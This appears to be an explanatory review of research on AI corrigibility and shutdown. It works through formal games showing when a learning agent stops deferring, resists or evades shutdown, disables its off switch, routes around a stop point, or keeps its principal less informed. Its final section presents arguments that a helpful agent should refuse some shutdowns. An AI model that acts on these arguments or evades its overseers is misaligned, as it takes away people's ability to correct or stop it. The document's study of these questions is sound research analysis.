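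In the file-deletion game, the agent and its principal can achieve an expected payoff of at most 1.75, with the agent asking half the time. If the agent also learned which version of the operating system she has, it could run its code in the two cases where the versions match, worth 3 and 5, and switch itself off in the other two. The expected payoff would rise to (3 + 5)/4 = 2, and the agent would not need to ask her anything.

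Giving the principal more information looks like a natural remedy. Garber and colleagues constructed a variant of the game in which it has the opposite effect. The computer now runs version 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, each equally likely. The code is equally likely to be type A or type B, and only the agent knows which. Running it has these payoffs:

| | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 1 | −5 |
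| Version 1.1 | −2 | 3 |
| Version 2.0 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose first that the principal can see only the first digit of the version number. If the agent always asks, she should refuse when the digit is 1, because the four possible payoffs average −0.75, and agree when it is 2. This gives an expected payoff of 1, and no other arrangement does better, so the agent always defers.

If she can see the full version number and the agent still always asks, she should refuse on version 1.0 and agree on the other two, for an expected payoff of about 1.17. They can do better if the agent runs type A code without asking and asks only about type B. When it asks, she can infer that the code is type B, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees otherwise. The expected payoff rises to 1.33, and the agent now defers only half the time.

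The principal's extra knowledge makes it possible to run the code in every case except the one worth −5. But she can identify that case only if she knows which type of code the agent has. The agent lets her know by asking about type B and acting on type A without asking. If it asked about both types, she couldn't infer the type from its question.

Letting the agent and principal communicate doesn't reliably fix this. If the agent can tell the principal everything it has observed, always deferring becomes optimal again. But Garber and colleagues also constructed games in which an agent that always defers will defer arbitrarily rarely once a single message is added to a limited vocabulary. Giving the agent less information can also make it defer less.

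The researchers found that these effects occur even when the principal infers nothing from being asked and decides only on what she has seen herself. Giving her more information can still make the agent defer less, and can even lower the payoff they share. The agent could therefore have an incentive to keep her less informed.

These proofs by counterexample show that a better-informed principal does not always get more deference. They don't show how often the reverse happens, and Garber and colleagues leave open whether their examples resemble common situations. Their results also describe the best possible pair of strategies. Finding that pair is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it efficiently in every case, so trained agents may behave differently.

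### Several agents and one supervisor

A principal may also have to supervise more than one learning agent. In *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games*, Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop (2025) gave each of two agents three moves: take action α, take action β, or ask the principal to choose between them. The agents are unsure which of two games describes her preferences. In the case where they share a belief about her reliability, she picks the best available outcome with probability *p* and the worst one otherwise. In a Nash equilibrium, neither agent would gain by changing its strategy alone. The researchers call the system corrigible when it has only one Nash equilibrium and both agents ask in it.

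In one pair of games, both agents receive the same payoff:

| First agent | Second agent | Payoff in game 1 | Payoff in game 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | α | 3 | 3 |
| α | β | 4 | 1 |
| β | α | 1 | 4 |
| β | β | 2 | 2 |

The agents could be two industrial robots that don't know which of them should process which resource. The paper shows its results as coloured maps of belief against *p*, but one case can be worked out by hand from the payoffs. If *p* is 0.9, asking is best for both agents, given that the other asks, only while they give each game at least an 18% chance. Once they are more than 82% sure of game 1, the first agent does better to take α on its own. If *p* is 1, any uncertainty keeps both of them asking.

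Learning would move the agents from the middle of such a map, where they ask, towards an edge, where at least one stops asking. Dable-Heath and colleagues discuss this only in an appendix on further work. They propose that the agents update their beliefs from noisy human feedback, and hypothesise that the agents will converge on the principal's true preferences and eventually lose corrigibility. They say in one sentence that they observed this with a supervisor who was not perfectly rational, but they give no parameters, number of updates or plot, so the observation is much weaker evidence than Milli and colleagues' simulations. The maps are better evidence, but they are calculations for fixed beliefs.

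The main text also contains a theorem about a defending agent that can ask a human for help against an adversary, as in network security. If the human is rational and on its side, any relevant uncertainty about the payoffs gives the defender a reason to ask. If she chooses at random, it never strictly prefers to ask. For cases in between, the researchers averaged over pairs of games with two moves each. They found that the highest error rate on her part at which the defender still asks rises almost in proportion to its uncertainty, so it tolerates fewer mistakes as it becomes surer of the game.

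When two agents interact, an agent may ask more often as the principal becomes less reliable. This can happen, for some beliefs, when the agents might be in a game like rock-paper-scissors, where each one's best move depends on the other's. It can't happen in the single-agent game with a fixed error rate, where a less reliable principal always makes waiting less attractive.

### Longer plans and more questions

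Most useful tasks take many steps, and an agent might ask its principal to approve a whole plan instead of a single action. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* argues that the principal will make more mistakes as plans grow longer, because she has to work out what the agent would do under each of her possible later replies. In the paper's example, she approves a good plan 90% of the time and wrongly tells the agent to shut down the other 10%. If she erred that often on bad plans too, the agent in the worked example would stop deferring at the second observation instead of the fifth. An agent that becomes more capable may well both learn more about its principal and propose longer plans, and each change would reduce Δ.

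As a partial fix, Freedman and Gleave suggest that the principal could approve only plans in which the agent checks with her before each small step, since she can judge small steps more accurately. But the number of questions grows in proportion to the length of the task, and if they take up her attention, the agent has a reason to skip those with the smallest Δ, which are often about preferences it has already learned. A reader's comment under the post also objects that small steps are not always easy to judge. Someone asked to approve data sent over the internet one bit at a time would have no idea what the finished message would do.

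These are informal arguments with small numerical illustrations, not theorems about agents in general. Freedman and Gleave find some reassurance in their examples, where an agent that fails to shut down when told usually pauses or looks for more information, and is unlikely to carry out the plan its principal has just refused. They suggest treating corrigibility as a matter of degree, since this behaviour could still avert a catastrophe. But the principal can refuse a plan only if the agent asks first. In the worked example, the agent stops asking after the fifth observation and goes ahead with the action, although it still estimates about a one-in-nine chance that its principal would want to stop it.

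## Why an agent that expects to learn may resist correction now

An agent that has already learned most of what its principal wants may stop asking her. In Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, Yudkowsky describes an agent that is still very unsure what people want and believes that they know better. Because it expects to find out what they want, it already has a reason to keep them from switching it off.

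### Five options that favour shutdown

Yudkowsky begins with the case for deference. An agent believes that one of three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, is right, and gives each a probability of 1/3. He calls this prior, together with the rule by which the agent learns which function is right, a meta-utility function. No outcome comes close to the best available under all three functions. The agent also expects people's behaviour to reflect the right function. If Uᵢ is right, people left to themselves will pursue some goal Vᵢ of their own, and what they achieve will be fairly good by the standard of Uᵢ.

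In Astral Codex Ten's retelling, the three candidates are that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. The agent comes to favour the first and starts making blue paperclips, and its programmer lunges for the off switch. He would hardly do that if blue paperclips were what he wanted, so the agent rules them out and gives each of the other two goals a probability of 50%. It then has five options:

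1. It can carry on making blue paperclips.
2. It can switch to red paperclips.
3. It can switch to yellow staples.
4. It can pursue the average of the two remaining goals, for example by making some of each.
5. It can shut down and leave people to pursue whatever they want.

The agent has just ruled out the goal behind option 1. Option 4 is by definition the best it can do on its present beliefs, so options 2 and 3 cannot beat it. That leaves a choice between option 4 and shutting down. Let *u* be the outcome of option 4, and let *v*₂ and *v*₃ be what people achieve alone if U₂ or U₃ is the right goal. Shutting down wins if:

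½U₂(*v*₂) + ½U₃(*v*₃) > ½U₂(*u*) + ½U₃(*u*)

The same comparison works for any number of goals:

Σ P(Uᵢ)Uᵢ(*v*ᵢ) > max over *o* of Σ P(Uᵢ)Uᵢ(*o*)

On the left, the outcome changes with the goal because people know what they want, while on the right, the agent has to choose a single outcome *o* to cover all the goals it still thinks possible. Shutdown may therefore have the higher expected value even if people are less capable than the agent and want something a little different from any of its candidate goals.

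An agent that is unsure which goal is right may accept shutdown even if people are less capable than it is. How much less capable they can be depends on how many candidate goals remain and how badly those goals conflict. If value is proportional to quantity, an agent that splits its resources equally between two goals gets half of the maximum whichever is right, and one that splits them between a hundred gets a hundredth. Yudkowsky thinks a realistic agent would have a very wide range of candidates, which gives it more reason to accept shutdown. But if paperclips and staples were the only two possibilities, he says, a universe filled half with each would probably score better than anything people would plausibly do, so the agent would have reason to resist.

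### The sixth option

The list leaves something out. The agent could avoid shutdown, gather as much evidence as it can about which goal is right, and only then act. Suppose that the evidence would settle the matter, that *u*ᵢ is the best outcome the agent can achieve for goal Uᵢ, and that evading people and learning from them has a total cost of *c*. The agent then does better to resist shutdown if:

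*c* < Σ P(Uᵢ)[Uᵢ(*u*ᵢ) − Uᵢ(*v*ᵢ)]

The right-hand side is how much better the agent expects to do than people at pursuing whichever goal turns out to be correct. The earlier condition favoured shutdown when the agent was considering many conflicting goals, because any single guess would then be poor. An agent that can learn which goal is correct doesn't have to guess, so adding more candidate goals makes shutdown more attractive only if it also makes the correct one harder to find or increases the resources needed to find it.

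It is also hard to have the first argument without the second. The agent had reason to accept shutdown because people's behaviour tracks the right goal, but this also makes their behaviour evidence of what the goal is. Yudkowsky considers making the goal unlearnable and finds that this undermines the reasons for deferring too.

An example with invented numbers, not Yudkowsky's, shows the size of the effect. Two possible goals remain, and they are equally likely. The agent scores 1 if it pursues the right goal and 0 if it pursues the wrong one, while people working alone score 0.7 whichever goal is right.

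| Option | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Guess one goal, or split resources between the two | 0.5 |
| Shut down | 0.7 |
| Evade shutdown, learn the goal, then act | 1 − *c* |

The agent shuts down if the last row is left out, but with that row included, it resists whenever *c* is below 0.3. Here *c* is the value lost by resisting, which includes the resources and time the agent spends, any harm it does to people by evading them, and the risk of failure. If one attempt in five failed and people then switched the agent off as they had intended, that risk alone would lower the value of the sixth option by 0.06.

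The figure of 0.5 for splitting holds if value is proportional to resources. If returns diminish, so that half the resources yield about 0.71 of the full value, splitting narrowly beats shutdown, and the agent resists even if it doesn't plan to learn anything.

Real evidence is rarely conclusive. Suppose instead that each observation of people's behaviour points to the right goal 80% of the time, independently of the others, and costs 0.01. Evading shutdown costs 0.1. The agent decides in advance how many observations to make and then pursues the goal that most of them favour:

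| Observations | Chance of choosing the right goal | Expected value after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 0.400 |
| 1 | 80.0% | 0.690 |
| 3 | 89.6% | 0.766 |
| 5 | 94.2% | 0.792 |
| 7 | 96.7% | 0.797 |
| 9 | 98.0% | 0.790 |

An agent that could make only one observation would accept shutdown, since 0.690 is less than 0.7, but one that could make three would resist. The two agents are equally unsure today and have the same opinion of people's abilities. They behave differently because the second expects to learn more.

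### What the off-switch game leaves out

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues anticipated this possibility in the conclusion of their off-switch paper, where they write that an agent with sources of information besides the principal's decision might have an incentive to disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide for itself whether to act.

Their paper doesn't work out how strong this incentive would be, but it is easy to calculate for the agent whose belief about U has mean 1 and standard deviation 2. Waiting for a perfectly rational principal gives this agent an expected utility of 1.396. Learning U exactly from another source could give it no more, because in both cases the action goes ahead whenever U is positive and never when U is negative. Disabling the switch can therefore at best match waiting, and it is worse if the agent loses any utility in the process. If the principal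 errs 5% of the time, waiting gives an expected utility of 1.306, and the agent would disable the switch and learn U elsewhere if it could do so while losing less than about 0.09.

Other information thus poses no threat in the original game as long as the principal is perfect. Yudkowsky's agent has more to lose from being switched off. In the off-switch game, pressing the switch cancels one action that was not worth taking. In Yudkowsky's example, it also ends everything the agent could have done after correcting its mistake. Shutdown has a similar effect in the 100-round game, where Freedman and Gleave's agent ignored an order to shut down so that it could propose a better action.

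### If people would restart the agent

A reader commenting on the argument pointed out that people who shut the agent down, the fifth option, would almost certainly go on to use AI, quite possibly an improved version of the same agent. This makes shutdown more attractive, both intuitively and by the agent's own standards, than it would be if people had to manage without help.

In the example with two goals, suppose people would repair and restart the agent, and the repaired agent would achieve a value of 0.98. Shutdown is then worth 0.98 instead of 0.7, so the original agent resists only if evading shutdown and learning would lose less than 0.02 of value in total. Almost any risk of failure, or any harm to people, would make it comply.

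The size of the change depends on how sure the agent is that the restart will happen and succeed. If it gives this a probability of *r*, and expects people to achieve a value of 0.7 otherwise, shutdown is worth 0.7 + 0.28*r*. An agent that could evade shutdown and learn while losing only 0.1 of value would prefer to shut down only if *r* were above about 71%.

The 0.98 also has to be the old agent's own estimate, measured by the goals it considers possible. It might well give that estimate for a repair to a faulty planner or a broken arm. *The Veto Variable* makes the related point that an agent certain of its objective may still value intervention if it expects its overseers to catch errors in how it pursues that objective. In the example, an agent that knew the right goal but would fail to achieve it a third of the time without supervision would expect only 0.67 from acting alone, and would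 do better to shut down even if evasion carried no penalty.

The case is different when people want to repair the agent's values by replacing a meta-utility function that would lead it to learn the wrong goal. On Arbital, Yudkowsky argues that by default, an agent will treat this change as a fixed-goal agent treats a change to its goal. If the old agent expects the new one to score 0.4 by the old agent's current standards, the prospect of a restart makes shutdown less attractive to it than leaving people to work alone. The commenter also recognised that an agent would have to judge whether to trust a new version of itself. The restart objection is therefore strongest when the agent already has the right goal among its candidates. Whether a sensible design could leave that goal out is a separate dispute.

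### Whether the agent behaves as if it had already learned

Yudkowsky goes further than claiming that resistance can benefit the agent. He expects a sufficiently intelligent agent with an uncertain goal to accept or resist correction exactly as it would if its programmers had given it its eventual goal from the start. His argument relies on the fact that ideal Bayesian reasoners cannot expect their beliefs to move in a particular direction, because they would already have moved them. If people can foresee that the agent will eventually want to act without interference, a sufficiently capable agent can foresee it too, and so behaves as if it had already reached that point. He thinks human-level reasoning, or perhaps less, would be enough for this.

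The agent can't foresee which goal it will settle on. Before making its seven observations, the agent in the example assigns a 50% probability to its goal being red paperclips and 50% to yellow staples. It expects to become fairly confident of one of them, but each is equally likely, so on average its future belief equals its present one. For now it makes neither product and watches, whereas if it acted as though it had learned the goal, it would already be making one of them.

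The agent can foresee that it will want to act alone, because whichever goal proves right, it will expect to do better by pursuing that goal itself than by leaving the task to people. The decision about the switch depends only on this expectation, so the agent can make it before it knows the goal.

Even in how it responds to the switch, an agent that has yet to learn its goal differs slightly from one that already knows it. An agent that knew its goal would resist shutdown if it lost less than 0.3 by doing so. The learning agent also loses 0.07 by making its observations and has a 3.3% chance of choosing wrongly, so it resists only if evading shutdown loses it less than about 0.2. Between those two figures, only the learning agent accepts shutdown. The difference shrinks as the agent loses less by observing and learns more reliably, and one would expect both of the highly capable agents Yudkowsky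 has in mind.

His premise is also stronger than it needs to be. An agent may have a reason to resist even if it can't predict that it will want to act alone, because it can shut down later if that proves best but can't undo a shutdown. Suppose its goal is equally likely to be red paperclips or staples. It would reach 1 with paperclips but only 0.5 with staples, while people would reach 0.7 with either. It could evade shutdown, learn which goal was right, and switch itself off if the answer was staples. Ignoring any losses from evading and learning, this plan is worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.85, compared with 0.7 for shutting down now. The agent therefore resists if those losses are less than 0.15, even though there is an even chance that it will end up agreeing that people should take over.

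*utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, a post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes an agent's uncertainty about its goals from its expectation of learning more about them. An agent that can learn nothing more marginalises, meaning that it acts on the average of its possible goals. The intuition that an uncertain agent will be cautious therefore applies only if the agent expects to gain information. The post measures expected information gain by how far the agent expects its beliefs to diverge from its current ones after some number of steps.

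In Yudkowsky's example, expecting to learn more gives the agent a reason not to fill the world with paperclips yet, since it may soon discover that people wanted staples. It also gives the agent a stronger reason to avoid shutdown, because a switched-off agent will never use what it would have learned. An agent could therefore be careful, ask many questions and avoid irreversible actions, and still resist shutdown. Its principal might see this caution and wrongly conclude that the agent would also accept being shut down.

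### Russell and Yudkowsky on waiting

In the exchange that Astral Codex Ten published in 2022, Russell described an agent that starts with a weak prior and gradually converges. He expected it to act cautiously, ask permission and observe more as long as it could still learn something.

Yudkowsky replied that an agent doesn't need to be certain before it stops exploring. It stops when it no longer expects to find evidence that would resolve its remaining doubts. Later in the exchange, he described this as the point where information is worth less than what the agent gives up to get it. The agent can also foresee that point, and will defend itself now in order to reach it. The agent in the second table stops after seven observations, with a 3.3% chance of being wrong, because it would have to give up 0.02 for two more and they would improve its chances of being right by only 0.014.

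Elsewhere in the exchange, Russell treated the sixth option as a move in the off-switch game, with "do nothing, keep observing" as the agent's proposed action. He argued that, as with any other action, the agent does best to announce it and let the human decide, unless it is already certain what the human will decide. It might be uncertain because it is using scarce resources or blocking a railway line, for example. Russell thought MIRI's argument failed unless continued observation was guaranteed to be harmless, and in that case he didn't see what the issue was.

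This reply depends on how much the agent learns from its principal's decision about the value of staying on. Suppose, in another invented example, that the agent proposes to keep observing and is sure to learn the right goal. It thinks there is an 80% chance that staying on will cost 0.1, and a 20% chance that it is in somebody's way and staying on will cost 0.6. Before it hears from its principal, staying on is worth 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8, and shutting down is worth 0.7. If she knows the cost and never makes mistakes, she will refuse only if the cost is 0.6. If she refuses, the agent learns that staying on is worth 0.4, which is less than 0.7, so it shuts down.

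Russell's conclusion holds here even if the human makes a fair number of mistakes. The agent obeys a refusal as long as it thinks she gets such decisions wrong less than about 27% of the time. If she errs 30% of the time, her refusal raises the probability of the higher cost only to 37%. Staying on is still worth about 0.72, so the agent does better by ignoring her.

In Yudkowsky's example, the agent learns from people rushing to the switch only that making blue paperclips was a mistake. They have not considered and rejected a plan in which it stops making them, watches for a while and then acts. If the agent thinks people have rejected that plan, and trusts their judgement, Russell is right that it should defer. But they would have to judge the whole plan, including what the agent will do after it has finished observing. Russell's question about harmless observation covers only the first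 part, and an agent that does no damage while it watches can still do a great deal once it acts on what it believes it has learned.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) also argues that a request to shut down can carry more information, because it changes the agent's beliefs about what will happen if it doesn't comply. The paper adds that agents that care about respecting human preferences probably also care whether they try to avoid orders that express those preferences. In the example with two goals, people's dislike of being defied would then lower the value of evasion. If it lowered that value by more than 0.3 under both goals, the agent would shut down however much it could learn by staying on. This reply works only for an agent whose candidate goals give weight to people's orders, which goals that concern only paperclips and staples do not.

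Yudkowsky more generally doubts that an attempt at shutdown would be enough to make an agent stop. On Arbital, he asks why an agent that sees people moving towards the button would not just update its beliefs and carry on. An agent normally thinks it good to act on its current beliefs, and better to act on beliefs that include the new evidence. To accept shutdown because people know better, it would have to believe that its reasoning will still lead to a worse result than theirs after it has accounted for everything, including their attempt to stop it.

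Yudkowsky compares this belief to the decision theory puzzle Death in Damascus. A man must stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death, an excellent predictor, has told him that whichever he chooses will be wrong. The warning doesn't help him, because it also covers the choice he makes after hearing it. An agent that could believe something similar about its own conclusions might see shutdown as the one choice the warning didn't cover. Yudkowsky suggests this as a research direction, and says it is unclear whether any decision theory handles the puzzle in a way that designers could adapt for corrigibility.

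## What happens if the agent's final beliefs are wrong, and whether it matters if they are right

Carey added a programming error to a small game to see how it would affect an agent that learns its principal's preferences. Those preferences depend on a parameter θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Only the principal knows its value. The agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1. The principal tells the agent which action to take. The agent then updates its belief about θ and takes whichever action it expects to be worth more to the principal.

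The agent has the correct formula nine times out of ten. Otherwise, its formula has a plus sign where the minus should be, so it believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ. It does not know that its formula could be wrong.

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 1 | 1 |
| Risky action, true value | 2 | −50 |
| Risky action, by the faulty formula | 2 | 54 |

The faulty agent is as unsure of θ as the working one, but it prefers the risky action in both columns. An order can only change its beliefs about θ, so no order changes what it does. It also learns nothing about θ from the principal's orders. Carey's agents assume that the principal orders the best action, apart from a chance of less than 1% that she picks an order at random. Under the faulty formula the risky action is always best, so the agent treats an order to play safe as a random pick, which is equally likely whatever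 θ is.

The faulty formula and a θ of 1 occur together 5% of the time. When they do, the principal loses 50, which contributes −2.5 to the expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever she does. With the best possible orders it is −1.05, compared with 1.5 if the formula were always right.

### Adding an off switch to the game

Carey then lets the principal order a shutdown, worth 0, after the agent starts on the risky course but before it does any damage. The faulty agent values continuing at 2 or 54, so it ignores the order and the −2.5 is unchanged.

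The result changes if programmers hard-code the agent to shut down whenever she orders it. She can then order the safe action first and a shutdown second. A working agent takes the safe action, worth 1. A faulty one ignores the first order but must obey the second, which is worth 0. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9, and she could raise it to 1.45 by letting the risky action run when θ is 0.

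This works only if the agent has to pass the point where she can stop it. When Carey adds a route to the risky payoff that avoids that point, the faulty agent takes it, and the result is −2.5 again. By the agent's formula, she would order a shutdown only by mistake, but she does sometimes make mistakes, and the detour keeps those mistakes from stopping the agent.

Rewarding the agent for shutting down doesn't reliably help. If the reward is large, a working agent shuts down too, and the game is worth nothing. Under one version of utility indifference, the agent gets as much for shutting down as it would have expected from carrying on. A small gain or loss then decides whether the faulty agent takes the detour out of the principal's reach. It might gain a little, for example, by putting the button's hardware to another use.

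Milli and colleagues had proposed policy mixing as a safeguard against wrong models. The agent obeys every order for a fixed number of steps and then checks whether its model would have predicted them. If so, it starts to act on its own estimates; if not, it defers from then on. In a repeated version of the sign-error game, this check would catch the fault whenever θ is 1, because the principal would keep ordering the safe action while the faulty model kept predicting the risky one.

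Carey describes an error that testing the model's predictions would miss. At each step the principal chooses between a better action and a worse one, but the agent is programmed to treat the two as a single action, which it always carries out in the worse way. Its model predicts that she will take this single action, and either choice counts as taking it, so the predictions are always correct. The agent then does the worse thing indefinitely. If the better action was shutting down, it ignores every later order to do so.

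These games show only that such failures are possible, since Carey chose the 10% error rate and the loss of 50. There is reason to expect similar failures in practice, because nobody can reason exactly over all possible worlds and values. Designers will have to rely on approximations, any of which could contain a bug or leave out something that later matters. Milli and colleagues' theorem that a robot never loses on average by departing from orders doesn't rule out these failures, because it requires the robot's posterior to be correct.

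The faulty agent cannot be corrected because it gives its formula a probability of exactly 1. A little doubt would change this. Suppose the agent thinks the minus sign might be right, and that the principal gives the wrong order once in 200 times. One order to play safe stops the agent if it gave the minus sign a prior probability above about 0.5%. If it gave the minus sign one chance in a billion, four such orders stop it. This assumes the agent treats her mistakes as independent. If it thinks she may be making the same mistake every time, repeated orders give it much less evidence.

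### When a fully informed agent shuts down

If the agent's final beliefs are right, the results are better. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, call an agent "shutdown aligned" if it always shuts down when, given what its principal has observed, she would do better to have it off than to let it continue. They prove that an assistance-game agent has this property under four conditions:

1. The agent's observations tell it the principal's values with certainty.
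2. The agent's own decision determines whether it shuts down.
3. The principal never asks for a shutdown that would leave her worse off.
4. The agent knows everything that the principal has observed, apart perhaps from her values, which the first condition covers.

The first condition describes a fully updated agent whose final beliefs are correct. Learning therefore helps make this agent shut down when it should, although Carey and Everitt say the four conditions hold only in restricted circumstances.

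Shutdown alignment does not require obedience. In Carey and Everitt's running example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what she tells it, but it works out what she values and shuts down when it needs to, so it meets the definition. If her values changed so that she cared only about being obeyed, and the chatbot kept to its policy, the result would be worth −1 to her, compared with 0 if it shut down.

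### Why more data may not correct the error

An agent that infers what a person wants from what she does needs some account of how her wants lead to her actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this account a planner. It takes a reward function and produces behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. They imagine an agent that already knows what she would do in every situation, so that watching her longer could teach it nothing. They prove that every possible reward function fits her behaviour if the agent pairs it with a suitable planner. Three of the pairs that fit are:

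- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to do anything other than what she does, and always fails.
- She wants nothing, and would behave this way whatever her reward function was.

An agent cannot rule out these three explanations by preferring the simplest theory that fits the evidence, as scientists usually do. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and find that the three are about as short as any explanation of her behaviour can be. A sensible account of her aims and biases is probably longer, though they argue for this informally and leave it as a conjecture. They also show that reversing both the reward function and the planner in any account that fits produces another that fits, with a program that is barely longer, so an agent cannot use simplicity to tell whether a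 person is pursuing her goals or their exact opposites.

Suppose the coffee robot's principal has a fixed favourite drink, the robot starts out 75% sure it is coffee, and she picks tea on nine mornings out of ten. If the robot assumes that she usually picks her favourite, it soon becomes almost certain that she prefers tea. If it allows a 1% chance that she usually picks the drink she likes less, the probability that she prefers tea rises to about 97% and stays there, however many breakfasts the robot watches, because a coffee lover who chose that way would also pick tea on nine mornings out of ten. If the robot thinks she is equally likely to choose either way, it learns nothing about her taste and remains 75% sure that she prefers coffee.

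Few designers would give the odd sort of person a 50% probability, but they can't justify that judgement by observing the breakfasts alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call such judgements normative assumptions, and they don't think the situation is hopeless. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must share assumptions that designers could try to identify and build into the agent.

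Less perverse mistakes about people can also mislead an agent. The machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans ran inverse reinforcement learning on an imaginary person called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last day. One model assumed that she chooses rationally apart from random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. When she finished the task, the model attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had begun. A second model allowed that Alice might give too much weight to the near future, which makes people procrastinate. It never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

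Designers who know about a bias can therefore let the agent learn whether a person has it. Biases that nobody has thought of are harder to protect against, because a wrong model can predict very well. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which she enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that has her goal right but contains small errors about how she pursues it could easily score lower. A safeguard that tests models by their predictions, such as policy mixing, might then approve the wrong one. The mistake would become apparent if a shortcut to the goal became available, because the wrong model predicts that she would ignore it.

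Even that kind of test sometimes fails. Steinhardt and Evans give the example of Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that works for everyone were available. The theory that he values smoking predicts what he would do in many hypothetical situations. People who know about addiction may still conclude that he doesn't value it, and would not want an AI assistant to offer him cigarettes. Steinhardt and Evans conclude that standard algorithms would not find a person's true values even with data from an unlimited number of random hypothetical scenarios. They mention the suggestion that the choices people make after long reflection are a better guide, but say it remains difficult to turn this into a safe and practical algorithm.

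Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, isolates the difficulty in what he calls the easy goal inference problem, which is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a table listing what she would do after any sequence of observations. He considers even this problem wide open. Machine learning normally treats a more accurate model as a better one, but a perfectly accurate model of a person only lets an agent do what she would have done, mistakes included. To do better, the agent has to know which parts of her behaviour are mistakes, and a more accurate model of her behaviour doesn't identify them. Christiano thinks simple models of error are good enough for a task such as driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

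### What work on identifying preferences has found

The usual models of human error are simple. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* lists the three most common, including the noisily rational principal of the off-switch game. It argues that the true relationship between preferences and behaviour is much more complex than any of them. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) cites work in which learning how a person falls short of optimal behaviour improved inferences about what she wants. It adds that this work assumes her way of behaving doesn't change, whereas people may still be learning how to get what they want.

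More encouragingly, an agent may not need to identify a reward function completely to act well on it. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a 2022 proof that what an agent learns will carry over to new environments if the ones it has learned from differ enough in how actions change the world (formally, their transition matrices must be linearly independent). This addresses the ambiguity that comes from seeing a person in too few settings, but not the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann describe, which remains even after the agent has seen her in all of them.

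Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose a way of acting when some ambiguity is left over. Feedback narrows the possible reward functions down to a "feasible set", all of which explain it equally well. According to Lazzati and Metelli, most existing methods pick one of these arbitrarily and act as if it were the true one. They would instead have the system choose the option *x* whose worst possible loss is smallest:

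*x* = arg min over *x*′ of [ max over *r* in the feasible set of *L*(*r*, *x*′) ]

Here *L*(*r*, *x*′) is the loss from choosing *x*′ if *r* is the true reward function. The remaining worst-case loss measures how far the feedback falls short of what the task requires. If this loss is too large, designers have to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

This rule favours deference in the earlier example with two possible goals. If the agent can't find out which goal is right, it could lose 1 by guessing and would lose 0.5 by splitting its resources. It would lose only 0.3 by shutting down, because people working alone score 0.7 whichever goal is right. An agent that recognises an ambiguity it can't resolve may therefore have good reason to accept shutdown.

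But the people in this example must know something that their behaviour has not yet revealed. If they would act the same way whichever goal was right, as in Armstrong and Mindermann's reversed pairs, they would not reliably score well under both. Lazzati and Metelli's guarantee also requires the true reward function to be in the feasible set. An agent with Carey's sign error would leave that function out of the set and calculate its worst case without it.

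### The case for letting the agent refuse

Defenders of assistance games accept that a wrong model is dangerous, but deny that fully updated deference is a further problem. The agent in Astral Codex Ten's paperclip example assigns zero probability to what people actually want, a prior that nobody who favours uncertainty about the goal would recommend. If the true goal is among the candidates, an agent might still refuse to shut down because it believes shutdown would be bad by that goal. Its refusal serves people if that belief is right, and is otherwise a kind of mistake that more capable agents should make less often.

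On this view, the supposed problem reduces to two others. The first is a prior that assigns no probability to the truth. The second is that competition may lead developers to select systems for capability and neglect the accuracy of their beliefs, because calibration takes effort that a rival can skip. Both could be serious, but a system with bugs or badly calibrated beliefs would be dangerous under almost any approach to alignment.

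A prior that includes the true goal is easy to describe. It could cover every goal that a computer program can express and give shorter programs more weight. Reasoning with such a prior might be hopelessly difficult, but defenders regard this as a separate problem. Armstrong and Mindermann's result suggests a more basic objection. Including the true goal helps only if evidence can make it more probable than its rivals, and behaviour alone can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. The agent also needs the right rule for interpreting what it sees. Greater intelligence doesn't supply that rule, and an agent with the wrong one makes no mistake by its own standards.

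Some defenders go further and say that a truly helpful agent should refuse some shutdowns. A toddler in a rage may wish her parents dead, but parents who cared only about her good would not grant her wish. People distrust an agent that ends up maximising a fixed goal because they expect the goal to be wrong, but an agent in a correctly specified assistance game would take great care to get it right. If the agent had a billion years to act, spending a thousand of them to learn one more fact about human values would be worthwhile if the fact had more than about a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of the result.

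Defenders also doubt that a small error in the agent's model would lead it to a murderous goal. People leave a vast amount of evidence that they do not want to die, and they can say so. If the principal rushes to the switch in terror, and the agent's model gave that a one-in-a-billion chance, a good reasoner should suspect that the model has left something out and look for new hypotheses. This is a strong reply to Carey's sign error, which an agent able to question its own formula could discover. It is weaker against the model in which Bob values smoking, because nothing Bob does would be improbable under that model.

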